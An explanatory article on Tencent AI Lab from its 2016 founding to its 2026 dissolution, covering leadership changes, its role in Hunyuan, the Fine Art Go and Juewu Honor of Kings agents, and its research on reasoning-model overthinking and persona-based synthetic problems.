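# Tencent AI Lab, 2016 to 2026: game-playing programs, language research and medical AI

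## Who led the lab, its part in Hunyuan, and why it closed

Tencent AI Lab was the artificial intelligence laboratory of Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging app WeChat (Weixin in China) and publishes many of the country's online games. It opened in Shenzhen in April 2016 and added a branch near Seattle in 2017. Its researchers wrote a Go program called Fine Art and a family of agents called Juewu that play the mobile game Honor of Kings. They also published on speech and language, and built models for medicine and biology. Tencent dissolved the lab in March 2026 and moved part of its staff to the team that builds Hunyuan, the company's family of large AI models.

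Nearly all of this work used neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of a scan, the stones on a board or a piece of text, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Training is the search for weights that produce useful output. A computer measures how far the output is from what the developers want, uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

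The source of that measure of error depends on the method. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, such as tissue images labelled by pathologists, and the network learns to reproduce the labels. It may then do well on data that resemble the examples but badly on other data. In reinforcement learning, the program acts without being given right answers and receives a reward when things turn out well, such as when it wins a game. Training then makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. The main difficulty is working out which actions earned the reward, since it may arrive thousands of actions later.

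A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting one token after another. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions, using supervised learning on sample answers and reinforcement learning on ratings or on results that a program can check.

### Founding and the Seattle branch

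Yao Xing led the founding of the lab, according to *Tencent AI Lab revoked, some personnel merged into mixed elements* (2026), a machine-translated article from the Chinese technology outlet The Heart of Machines ("mixed elements" is a literal translation of Hunyuan). The lab belonged to Tencent's Technology and Engineering Group (TEG), which later housed most of the Hunyuan work too.

A little over a year after its founding, Tencent (2017) said the lab had more than 50 scientists and more than 200 engineers, whose job was to turn research results into applications. The scientists worked on machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and natural language processing. The company listed content, social products, online games and cloud services as areas of application. Bellevue Reporter's *Internet company Tencent expands AI research in Bellevue* gives examples for the first three: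 recommendation and search in Weixin and the news app Tian Tian Kuai Bao, chatbots on Tencent's social platforms, and Fine Art. By late 2017 Tencent employed about 70 AI researchers and 300 research engineers across its Shenzhen and Seattle sites.

Tencent claimed in the same 2017 announcement that more than a hundred of its products already used the lab's technology. That is a lot for a laboratory thirteen months old, and the company did not say what counted as use, but the claim fits the lab's ratio of four engineers to each scientist. Management still seems to have given the researchers a lot of freedom. Shen, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, wrote that according to company executives the lab worked without KPIs, the numerical performance targets common in Chinese internet companies.

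On 2 May 2017 Tencent announced the Seattle branch and named Dong Yu (Yu Dong in some sources) to run it. He also became deputy head of the whole lab. Yu had worked at Microsoft since 1998, most recently as a principal researcher on speech and dialogue, and was among the first people to apply deep neural networks to speech recognition. The Seattle branch was Tencent's first AI research site outside China, according to Meng in *Tencent appoints global AI expert to head new Seattle lab*.

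Tencent opened its office in Bellevue, a city next to Seattle, to recruit speech researchers. Xconomy's *Amid Global Race for A.I. Talent, China’s Tencent Sets Up Seattle Lab* describes the area as a world centre of speech research because of Amazon and Microsoft, and Tencent wanted some of the same talent. Its research institute had estimated that the world had only 300,000 AI experts, up to a third of them still in training. Other Chinese companies came to the area for the same reason. Alibaba already had an outpost there, and Baidu opened an office in Bellevue that October. Yu told Xconomy that the technologies underlying speech research "are almost the same across different languages", so a team in Washington State could work on products for Chinese speakers.

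Yu planned for about 20 researchers at the branch, and the Bellevue Reporter later gave a headcount of about 20. They worked on recognising and synthesising speech, identifying speakers, dialogue, and understanding and generating text. They had also begun work on medical uses, such as helping patients to book visits and recording conversations between doctor and patient. When the interviewer asked about rules for privacy, ethics and safety, Yu answered that speech and language were "probably less dangerous than other A.I. fields" and that the branch had no special team for such questions. This was an unremarkable view in 2017. Safety researchers later came to worry more about language models than any other kind of AI, and the lab's own staff published on their safety.

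### Changes at the top

Yao Xing set up the lab, but its first head in the ordinary sense was Zhang Tong, a machine-learning researcher who had run Baidu's Big Data Lab and worked at IBM and Yahoo. Zhang joined in February 2017, and Tencent announced the appointment on 23 March. Zhang stayed less than two years. At the turn of 2019, a Tencent spokesperson confirmed to Shen that Zhang was leaving to return to academia. Chinese reports said Zhang's last day was 31 December and the destination was the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Heart of Machines also reported that Zhang went back to Hong Kong to teach. Nobody at Tencent publicly hinted at a quarrel, and the company did not name a successor at the time.

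Zhang Tong's successor was Zhang Zhengyou, a computer vision specialist and former research manager at Microsoft. Press accounts from 2023 say he began leading AI Lab in 2018, the year he joined Tencent. That is hard to reconcile with Zhang Tong staying until the end of December, and 2018 may be only the year Zhang Zhengyou arrived and founded Robotics X, Tencent's robotics laboratory, which he ran alongside AI Lab. In 2021 Tencent promoted him to grade 17, the highest professional rank in the company's history, and he was the first researcher to reach it.

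Jiang Jie took over AI Lab from Zhang Zhengyou in a reorganisation in June 2024, while Zhang kept Robotics X. Jiang was a Tencent vice president who also held senior posts in TEG and the Corporate Development Group. The Heart of Machines gives no reason for the change. The lab had previously had two research scientists as leaders, and now had one with wider duties in the lab's division.

Dong Yu left after both Zhangs. The Heart of Machines reports that he resigned at the end of 2025. Yu writes on his personal website that he was distinguished scientist and vice general manager at the lab "till 2026", so he may have resigned in December and left some weeks later. He also writes there that he is now a vice president of applied research at Capital One, the American bank, and chief scientific adviser to the phone maker Transsion. He gives no reason for leaving.

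### The lab's part in Hunyuan

Tencent used the name Hunyuan before it had a chatbot. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the company already had a large model of that name, which it used to place and target advertisements (TechNode, 2023). By February 2023 it also had HunYuan-NLP-1T, a language model for Chinese. Tencent told Lv (2023, *Tencent Sets Up Team to Develop ChatGPT-Like Bot*) that it had used this model for advertising, search and dialogue in its products.

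In February 2023 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that Tencent had formed a team to build a ChatGPT rival under the name HunyuanAide. Tencent confirmed that the team existed and that Zhang Zhengyou led it. The other details come from 36Kr's unnamed sources, which TMTPost's *Tencent Said to Launch ChatGPT-Like Project Led by Chief Scientist* summarises in English. Three product managers worked under Zhang, two of them from AI Lab. Dong Yu was expected to handle reinforcement learning and multi-turn dialogue, in which each answer has to take account of earlier exchanges. Wang Di, the lab's assistant general manager, would oversee the large models, and Liu Tian of the strategy department would work on making money from them.

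AI Lab supplied the project's head and two of the three people directly under him, but the project did not belong to the lab. It had at least seven team leaders and seven sponsors, including Lu Shan, the president of TEG; the head of the cloud division; an executive from the games division; and Jiang Jie, who was not yet in charge of AI Lab. One team leader came from ARC Lab, a separate research group in another division. Deng's *Tencent’s ChatGPT rival gets special task force of executives* also describes a cross-departmental effort, with members from the data platform, cloud and games units.

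Tencent released the first public Hunyuan model in September 2023. It is difficult to say how much of it came from AI Lab. GMT8 Press' *Tencent revokes AI Lab* (2026) states that the lab took part in developing Hunyuan, without saying which parts. The best evidence is the 2023 organisation chart, but it shows how the work was assigned at the start of the project, and the actual division of work may have differed.

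### From the December reorganisation to the dissolution

On 17 December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist. (Yao Xing, the lab's founder, is a different person.) According to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), Yao Shunyu was part of the chief executive's office as chief scientist and reported to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. He also became head of two new departments, for AI infrastructure and large language models, and in that role he reported to Lu Shan at TEG.

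The infrastructure department builds the systems that Tencent uses to train its large models and run them for users. The same reorganisation created a data computing department and broke up the old Machine Learning Platform department, whose staff moved to the new teams, according to The Key Executives. AI Lab survived this round, so for three months TEG had both a ten-year-old research laboratory under Jiang Jie and a new language model department under Yao, each with people working on language models.

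That ended on 20 March 2026, when Tencent dissolved the lab in an internal notice. Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) reports the terms of the notice. Some staff would join the Hunyuan team under Yao, and the centre that ran the lab's university collaborations would continue. Jiang Jie would no longer oversee the lab, though he kept his other posts. The head of the multimodal department, which works on models that handle images, video and sound as well as text, would report to Lu Shan.

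The early reports say only that "some" staff would move. GMT8 Press names the language model department and the university collaboration centre as their destinations. By late July, Cheng wrote in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, an article adapted from 36Kr, that the lab's core research and development staff had moved to the language model department. None of these accounts gives a headcount or the number of people who left the company.

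No public report traces what became of the lab's games group, medical group or Seattle branch. There is one indirect clue about the games group. In August 2026 a rumour spread that Tencent's games division was merging ARC Lab with its own Game AI Engine department to form a new unit of 400 to 500 people. Wallstreetcn's *重组AI游戏部门？* reports that a person at Tencent denied this and said the Game AI Engine department had existed for a long time and regularly hired AI specialists. The games division thus has an obvious place for people with experience of game-playing agents, but it is unknown whether anyone from AI Lab went there.

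Tencent kept reorganising its AI teams after the lab closed. On 24 July 2026 it merged the language and multimodal departments under Yao into a single department for foundation models, the large general models on which a company builds many products. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) described multimodal AI as an area where Tencent had yet to distinguish itself. Several senior people left or changed jobs around the merger. Han Hu, who led research on multimodal understanding, and Zhong Zhao, who headed the image and video generation algorithms, reportedly resigned. In September Yonglong Tian, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of multimodal models, reporting directly to Yao, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

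Yao's researchers released new models both before and after the merger, under the shortened brand name Hy. Hy3 came out on 6 July 2026 and was the first major release of Yao's time. Hy4 followed on 4 November, and Tencent presented it as the first in the line to understand images. On 20 November the company published a safety evaluation card and the model's weights, which the licence allows anyone to use and modify commercially. The language part of Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). It uses a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into specialised blocks and saves computation by sending each token through only a few of them. Hy4 can take in about a million tokens at once.

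### Explanations for the closure

Tencent has not publicly explained the decision. GMT8 Press reported the day after the notice that the company had not responded, and the terms relayed by reporters cover only staff transfers and reporting lines. The available explanations come from journalists, their unnamed sources, and inference.

Caixin called the closure a consolidation meant to sharpen Tencent's focus as competition intensified. The Heart of Machines discussed it alongside the departure of the head of Alibaba's Qwen models and a resignation at DeepSeek, and concluded that competition among Chinese AI companies had entered a "more brutal and pragmatic" stage. These interpretations are the outlets' own and are plausible, but they would fit almost any reorganisation at a Chinese technology company that year.

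Cheng's account is more specific. Yao, on this telling, wanted to gather researchers and computing capacity around the language model department, and the transfer of AI Lab's core staff was part of that, together with hiring from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An unnamed Hunyuan researcher told 36Kr that Yao had repeatedly pressed Tencent's executives for more computing power. There was reason to think it scarce. Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025 came to 79.2 billion yuan, against 126 billion at Alibaba in the fiscal year to March 2026, though Cheng warns that total spending is a poor guide to spending on AI computing. A company with fewer chips than its rivals has a motive to stop dividing them among several research groups. (The shortage may since have eased: Wu and Li (2026), in *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says*, report that capital expenditure in the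 second quarter of 2026 was nearly triple that of a year earlier.)

This explanation has the most support of those offered, because it fits later events. Four months after the lab closed, Tencent treated the multimodal department in much the same way and put it under the same person. This shows a policy of concentration, but it doesn't show that Yao asked for the lab to be closed, and no one has said so on the record.

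The nature of the work may also help explain the closure. AI Lab was founded when scientists could develop a method, publish it, and pass it to engineers to fit into a product. Large language models leave less room for this division of labour. One training run uses many chips for weeks, and choices about data, model design and machinery all affect the same result. Cheng relates that a faulty batch of data in late May 2026, about a month before the release of Hy3, directly affected the model's performance, and that Yao warned the team that anyone who let it happen again would be out. If model building is like this, it makes sense to put research and engineering in one team. The reorganisation of December 2025 did roughly that by giving Yao both the infrastructure and the language model departments. This is an interpretation of the new structure, however, and Tencent has not given it as the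 reason for closing the lab.

The last explanation is duplication, though overlap among Tencent's AI laboratories explains rather little of what happened in March 2026. Youtu Lab, which dates from 2012, worked on computer vision, and WeChat AI worked on speech and chatbots. AI Lab studied all of these, and the three labs sat in different divisions. *AI 泅渡* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2022), a Peking University teaching case on Youtu, describes how each team at first offered its AI services to outside customers separately, until Tencent made its cloud business the single outlet for all three in 2021. Tencent had therefore dealt with the commercial side of the problem five years before AI Lab closed. The reported notice reorganised TEG, and neither Youtu nor WeChat AI belonged to TEG. The closure did remove a newer overlap within TEG, between AI Lab and Yao's language model department.

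## Matches against people in Go and Honor of Kings

### Fine Art

Tencent's Go program is slightly older than the laboratory. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capturing stones that they enclose completely. On 28 January 2016 Yao Xing messaged an engineer, Liu Yongsheng, to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program or would rather start with chess. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published the design of its Go program AlphaGo that month. According to Synced (2017), which interviewed Liu, he had a demonstration ready by 4 March that played at the level of an intermediate amateur, and the program first beat a professional on 23 August.

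Fine Art broadly followed AlphaGo's design. One neural network, the policy network, proposes promising moves, and another, the value network, estimates the chance of winning from a position. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations, focusing on the moves that look best so far. The team of 13 trained the networks on records of human games and on self-play. Professionals then helped find faults in Fine Art's play, which the developers could no longer judge themselves.

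Liu told Synced that the team had made the value network more accurate and had found better ways to generate training games, but he did not explain how. Yao promised academic papers with technical details and data, but none seems to have appeared. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) listed earlier Go programs in *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games*. They cited a paper for Facebook's OpenGo but none for Fine Art, although most of them worked at the lab. Outsiders therefore know Fine Art's general design but not the methods that were supposed to distinguish it from other programs.

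In March 2017 Tencent's Go program, Fine Art, entered the UEC Cup, an annual computer Go tournament in Tokyo with about 30 programs. Quartz reported that it won all 11 of its games, including two against the runner-up, Japan's DeepZenGo. AlphaGo did not take part. A week later Fine Art played without a handicap against Ichiriki Ryo, a Japanese 7-dan professional (the highest rank is 9-dan), who resigned after 157 moves. DeepZenGo beat Ichiriki the same day. Power (2017) noted in *The Power Report* that Fine Art passed up a chance to win by a large margin and played a small, safe move instead. Programs of this kind maximise the probability of winning, so the margin is a poor measure of their strength.

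Fine Art also played online. By 9 March 2017 it had won 406 of 534 games (76%) on Tencent's Go platform, many of them against well-known professionals. That figure includes games played by early, weaker versions. From mid-February it won about 90% of its games against national and world champions.

By 2018 the developers learned little from games without a handicap, so professionals started with two stones already on the board. On 17 January Fine Art gave this handicap to Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, and beat him in 77 moves. It had won 30 of 34 such games since an upgrade a week earlier, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. The handicap may have been smaller than it sounds. White normally receives extra points, called komi, because Black moves first, and in a traditional handicap game White gives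 up most of them. That November the professional Li Qincheng took two stones and beat Fine Art in an exhibition game. A contributor to the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) pointed out that Black still seemed to be giving White 7.5 points, which makes two stones worth roughly one. If the January games followed the same rule, Fine Art was giving roughly one stone in those too, which would still make its results remarkable.

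Fine Art lost to other programs too. It was a favourite to win a tournament in Inner Mongolia in August 2017, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition* (2017), but DeepZenGo won. Kong Jie, a Chinese professional, could choose one of the programs to assist him in a game against the winner, and he preferred the Taiwanese program CGI to Fine Art.

Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018) reports that Fine Art became the official training program of the Chinese national team on 23 April 2018. Five days later it lost again, to PhoenixGo, in the final of a tournament in Fuzhou. PhoenixGo was also a Tencent program, built by engineers who ran WeChat's servers. Results posted in a forum thread started by Vargo, *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt* (2018), show that Fine Art won all five of its games in the first stage, including one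 against PhoenixGo, but lost at least the first two games of the final. These are too few games to show which program was stronger. Yamashita's *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June* (2018) reports that Fine Art won all seven of its games in the first stage of another tournament that June.

The WeChat engineers had built PhoenixGo from DeepMind's published description of AlphaGo Zero, using thousands of idle servers to generate games. They then released the playing program and a trained network, but not the training code, according to BestHub's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. Other researchers could therefore run and test PhoenixGo, but not Fine Art.

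### From human records to self-play in Honor of Kings

The lab published far more about Juewu, its agents for Honor of Kings, a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). Each player controls one hero with its own skills, earns gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and computer-controlled creatures, and destroys the turrets that protect the enemy's base. Players act at the same time and see only part of the map.

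The first version, in December 2018, chose where on the map the heroes should go. One layer of the model recognised the phase of the game and another predicted the region that most needed attention. Synced (2018) opened its report by saying that Juewu had beaten the world's top player, but the test result it gave was a 48% win rate against people.

Ye and colleagues trained their agent, JueWu-SL, to move and fight using records of human matches. They divided the map into 576 squares and labelled moments in the matches with the square where the player next made a sustained attack and the action the player took. The network learned to predict both. JueWu-SL played competitively against people at High King, the highest rank in the game. Supervised learning is a quick way to reach this level, but it depends on good human examples. The agents that went on to beat professionals used reinforcement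 learning instead and could discover tactics absent from the records.

### Juewu, one against one

*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu et al., 2019) describes agents trained for duels in which both sides play the same hero. In a duel, each agent controls a single hero and does not need teamwork. Much less human data exists for duels because players mainly use this mode for practice.

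A duel in Honor of Kings lasts about 9,000 frames with more than 100 possible actions in each, which allows about 100⁹⁰⁰⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, sequences of actions. The researchers give a figure of 10³⁶⁰ for Go. The gap in difficulty is smaller than the gap between these numbers, because one frame's action rarely matters much in Honor of Kings, while one stone can decide a game of Go. In practice, Honor of Kings is hard because the agent has to act in real time without seeing everything, combine skills in quick succession, and wait a long time for the results of its choices. Heroes also differ so much that playing each one is almost a separate game.

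The agent received data from the game's software instead of looking at the screen. The data included about 1,600 numbers, such as each hero's health and the turrets destroyed, and two simple maps showing obstacles and heroes. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next, helped the agent learn sequences of skills. The agent chose an action every 133 milliseconds, about the response time of a top amateur.

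An action in Honor of Kings combines a button to press, a direction to move, a place to aim a skill and a unit to target. A network that predicted every combination would need a very large output. If three parts had ten options each, there would be 1,000 combinations but only 30 separate options. Ye and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict each part as if it were independent of the others. This is a simplification, since the right direction depends on the skill.

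An action mask restored some of these connections by ruling out choices that could not work, such as walking into a wall or using a skill that was still recharging. For one hero, the mask cut training time from 80 hours to 65 but left the agent no stronger, with a 50.5% win rate against the version without it. The LSTM raised the win rate against this basic version to 73%, and a mechanism for choosing targets raised it to 75%, though both made training slower. An agent with all three additions won 90% of its games against the basic version.

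The reward combined many small signals with the state of the turrets and the base. Killing the enemy hero had a weight of −0.5. The reward separately counted the gold and experience from a kill, so the negative weight presumably kept the agent from overvaluing kills.

The training algorithm was a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much one update can change the policy. PPO uses two quantities for each action. The ratio r is the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that actually played it. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and is negative if it turned out worse. Training maximises the average of

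min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A)

where "clip" forces r into the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. This works when the two policies are similar. Here, however, thousands of machines were generating games, often with older policies, and r could become very large. Take r = 10, A = −1 and ε = 0.2. The first term is −10 and the second is 1.2 × −1 = −1.2. The minimum is −10, so the clip has no effect, and one bad action can cause a huge update.

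Dual-clip PPO adds a lower limit when A is negative:

max(min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), cA)

With c = 3, the value the researchers used, this becomes max(−10, −3) = −3. Since −3 does not depend on r, this action also stops affecting the policy update.

Training one hero took 48 graphics processors and 18,000 processor cores, and each day of training produced about as much play as 500 years of human duels. One agent reached the level of the top 1% of players after about 30 hours and a professional level after about 70.

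Five leading professionals then each played a best-of-five match with a hero they specialised in. The agents won four matches 3–0 and one 3–1, taking 15 of 16 games. At a public event in Shanghai in August 2019, which offered a smartphone to anyone who beat an agent, the agents won 2,096 of 2,100 games.

### Juewu, five against five

In the standard game, an agent must also handle many possible line-ups of heroes, and one that meets them at random from the start has little chance to learn any of them well. A pool of 17 heroes allows C(17,10) × C(10,5) = 4,900,896 line-ups, counting the ways to choose ten heroes and divide them into two teams of five. A pool of 40 allows about 214 billion, more than 43,000 times as many. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the similar game Dota 2, supported 17 heroes, and an attempt to expand to 25 made training too slow and the agent weaker.

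*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the lab's solution, which starts with easy cases and has three stages.

1. The researchers divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate "teacher" network on each group by self-play. Within a group, the same five heroes always played the other five. The researchers used human match records to pick teams of about equal strength.
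2. They then combined the teachers in one larger "student" network, a process called distillation. The student played in the teachers' games, and training moved its action probabilities and its estimates of the game towards those of the relevant teacher.
3. Finally, the student continued with self-play on random line-ups from all 40 heroes.

This took 336 hours on 320 graphics processors and 35,000 processor cores. After 480 hours, training on random line-ups from the start was still 400 Elo points short of the target, a gap at which the stronger side should win about ten games out of eleven.

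The agent also needed to choose its heroes before a match. The lab used Monte Carlo tree search again, with picks in place of Go moves. Each point in the tree represents the heroes that both teams have chosen so far, and each branch is a possible next pick. A network trained on 30 million self-play matches predicted the winner from the ten heroes in a complete line-up. A second network was trained on these predictions to evaluate unfinished line-ups, so the search did not have to simulate the rest of every draft. Teams chosen this way won 68% of matches on average against teams of the heroes with the highest individual win rates.

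Between February and April 2020 the agent played 42 matches against professional teams and won 40, or 95.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is 83.8% to 99.4%. The lower limit is 83.8% because an agent with that true win rate would win 40 or more of 42 matches about 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 99.4% because an agent with that rate would win 40 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The calculation treats the matches as independent, which is doubtful because teams can learn from one week to the next.

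From May 1 to 5, the lab let players at about High King level play against the agent. It won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. With that many matches, chance could hardly have moved the win rate by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### How far the results reach

The matches are good evidence that Juewu could beat excellent players under the test conditions. Speed alone does not explain its wins, because the five-player agent took 193 milliseconds to respond and made 80.5 actions a minute, against 80.3 for top players. But it did have better information. Like the duelling agents, it read exact values from the game's software (9,227 of them), while its human opponents had to judge distances and health from a phone screen. The matches also used only some of the 101 heroes that Honor of Kings had in October 2020, so "full" in the paper's title refers to the rules of a match, not the choice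 of heroes.

It is harder to know how people would have done with more time to look for weaknesses. The professional teams played about four matches a week in total for ten weeks, and the public had five days. People won 14,767 of the public matches, but the overall win rate doesn't show whether those wins came from many players who each got lucky once or a few who found a trick that worked repeatedly.

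Self-play can make a Go program very strong against the sort of play it produces itself but leave it weak against other strategies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, which had learned by self-play. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo set to play at a superhuman level. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo failed to notice. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of the games. Human experts learned to use the same strategy.

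A video on the Chinese site Bilibili shows Fine Art misjudging similar positions. This suggests that Fine Art had the same flaw, though a series of lost games would be stronger evidence. Juewu also learned mainly from self-play, so its record against people playing normally does not rule out a comparable weakness.

Tencent also used the same techniques to test whether changes to a hero would make it too strong, and put weaker versions of the agent into the game as opponents. One professional coach said that copying some of the agent's unusual ways of sharing gold and experience had slightly helped the coach's team. The agent's inputs, actions and rewards were all specific to Honor of Kings, so using the method on another task would mean designing new ones and training again.

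In 2022 the lab and academic partners released Honor of Kings Arena, a research environment that lets outside researchers use Python to train agents in the game's one-against-one mode, with a choice of 20 heroes. The lab used it to study how well agents cope with a change of hero. An agent trained with one hero against one opponent did worse when the opposing hero changed or when it had to control a different hero itself. Training on several match-ups at once helped, as did distilling several specialised agents into one.

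## Experiments on language models and their safety

The lab's language groups first worked on speech recognition, translation and dialogue, then moved mainly to large language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Four of their papers from 2024 and 2025 deal largely with mathematical reasoning. Two measure how models waste effort on a problem. The other two, written by the Seattle branch, describe ways to generate problems for training models. Dong Yu co-wrote all four.

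Other researchers can check this work more easily than a match against professional Go or Honor of Kings players, because most of it used public tests and models that anyone can download. But each result describes particular models, and developers have since replaced nearly all of them.

### Wasted reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach well known in 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and DeepSeek-R1 soon followed, and users could read the working of both. Longer working tends to help with hard problems, but every token takes computing time.

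In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. The reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional ones. One of them, QwQ, reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901. It gave 13 solutions in all, some of them using binary and Roman numerals.

The researchers measured this waste with a score they called outcome efficiency. For each problem, they divided the number of tokens up to the first correct answer by the number of tokens in the whole response. A response that never contained a correct answer scored zero. They then averaged over all the problems. Suppose a model answers three problems:

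- It first gives the right answer after 39 of 901 tokens, which scores 4.3%.
- It first gives the right answer after 300 of 500 tokens, which scores 60%.
- It never gives the right answer, which scores 0%.

The average is about 21%. A response still earns credit if it reaches the right answer and later abandons it.

QwQ and R1 scored between 42% and 52% on three sets of school mathematics problems. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. Both models gave more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels, compared with 3.0 on the two hardest.

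A less accurate model can have a higher efficiency score, however. A conventional model usually gives one solution and stops, so its efficiency equals its accuracy. On MATH500, Llama-3.3-70B solved 75.4% of the problems and had an efficiency score of 75.4%, while R1 solved 96.4% and scored only 51.0%. The score also counts all checking after a correct answer as waste, but a model works without an answer key, and checking sometimes finds a mistake.

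For this reason Chen and colleagues tried to keep some of the checking. They had QwQ answer each training problem ten times and discarded the wrong responses. They used the longest correct response as the example to avoid. To make the example to prefer, they cut responses off after the second correct solution and kept the shortest result, so that the model would still check its work once. They then trained the model with SimPO, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

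| Test set | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after | Outcome efficiency before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (primary school) | 96.9%, 96.8% | 742, 382 | 41.9%, 77.6% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.8%, 96.0% | 773, 417 | 50.7%, 80.2% |
| MATH500 (school competitions) | 93.0%, 92.8% | 2,408, 1,331 | 52.3%, 80.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.6%, 59.1% | 3,228, 2,086 | 51.4%, 55.7% |
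| AIME 2024 (hard school competition) | 46.7%, 43.3% | 9,481, 5,155 | 38.4%, 39.8% |

The training cut tokens by 35% to 49% and barely changed accuracy on the first four sets. Stopping at the first correct solution cut more tokens on MATH500, to an average of 1,016, but lowered accuracy to 91.0%. The drop on AIME is one problem out of 30, too few to show whether shorter reasoning harms performance on hard problems.

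The AIME results also suggest that the training did more than remove repeated solutions. QwQ solved 46.7% of the problems and had an efficiency of 38.4%, so its successful responses usually reached the answer late, leaving little to cut afterward. Much of the saving probably came from shortening failed attempts and the working before the first correct answer.

A month later, many of the same researchers described what looks like the opposite fault in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They found that reasoning models' wrong answers were on average more than three times as long as their right ones, and that the models changed approach about five times as often in the wrong answers. They called this underthinking, because the models seemed to drop promising ideas too early. But hard problems could also produce this pattern, if they cause both more changes of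 approach and more mistakes.

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers split wrong responses into individual lines of thought. They gave each line and the correct answer to two other models and asked whether the line could have led to that answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that passed this test.

This figure may be too high. In a check on 90 examples, the judging method judged about 18% of incorrect lines of thought to be correct. If a response contains ten incorrect ones and the errors are independent, at least one will be judged correct 87% of the time. The errors are probably not fully independent, but many of the "abandoned" correct ideas may still have been wrong.

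An experiment that discouraged switching gives better evidence. A model scores every candidate before picking a token, and a candidate's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought. This required no training and made those words about 20 times less likely relative to other words.

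With the penalty, QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. QwQ also gained 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.6 on the hardest MATH500 problems, and R1 gained 1.0 on AIME. Simply telling R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly. The penalty seems to help, but the one large gain was measured on only 30 problems.

The two findings are compatible because a model that is bad at judging its own progress can both overthink and underthink. It overthinks when it continues after finding the answer, mostly on easy problems, and underthinks when it leaves a good approach before reaching an answer, mostly on hard ones. The remedies could interfere with each other, however. Training a model to be brief might make it give up sooner on hard problems, and penalizing it for switching approaches might keep it on a bad one.

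Later benchmarks therefore test for both faults. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of a score on easy questions, which falls when a model thinks for too long, and accuracy on hard ones, so a model must do well on both to get a high total. Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning scored 97.4% on the easy part but only 32.1% on the hard part, for a total of 48.3%. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) extends the study of overthinking beyond mathematics and science. Researchers outside the lab have taken up the problem, though the original measurements are of models about two years old.

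### Problems written by models

Reasoning models need many problems to train on, but asking a language model for a million mathematics problems produces many near-repeats. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, got more variety by adding a short description of a person to each request. When the description was of a researcher in chemical kinetics, for example, the model wrote a problem about how long a compound takes to decompose.

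The researchers collected the descriptions of people, called personas, in two ways. First, they showed a language model text from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write or like it. This misses people who leave few traces online, such as young children, so they also asked who might have a close relationship with each person already described. A children's nurse could lead to a patient, for instance. They repeated this question for up to six steps from the first person. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas, most only a sentence or two long.

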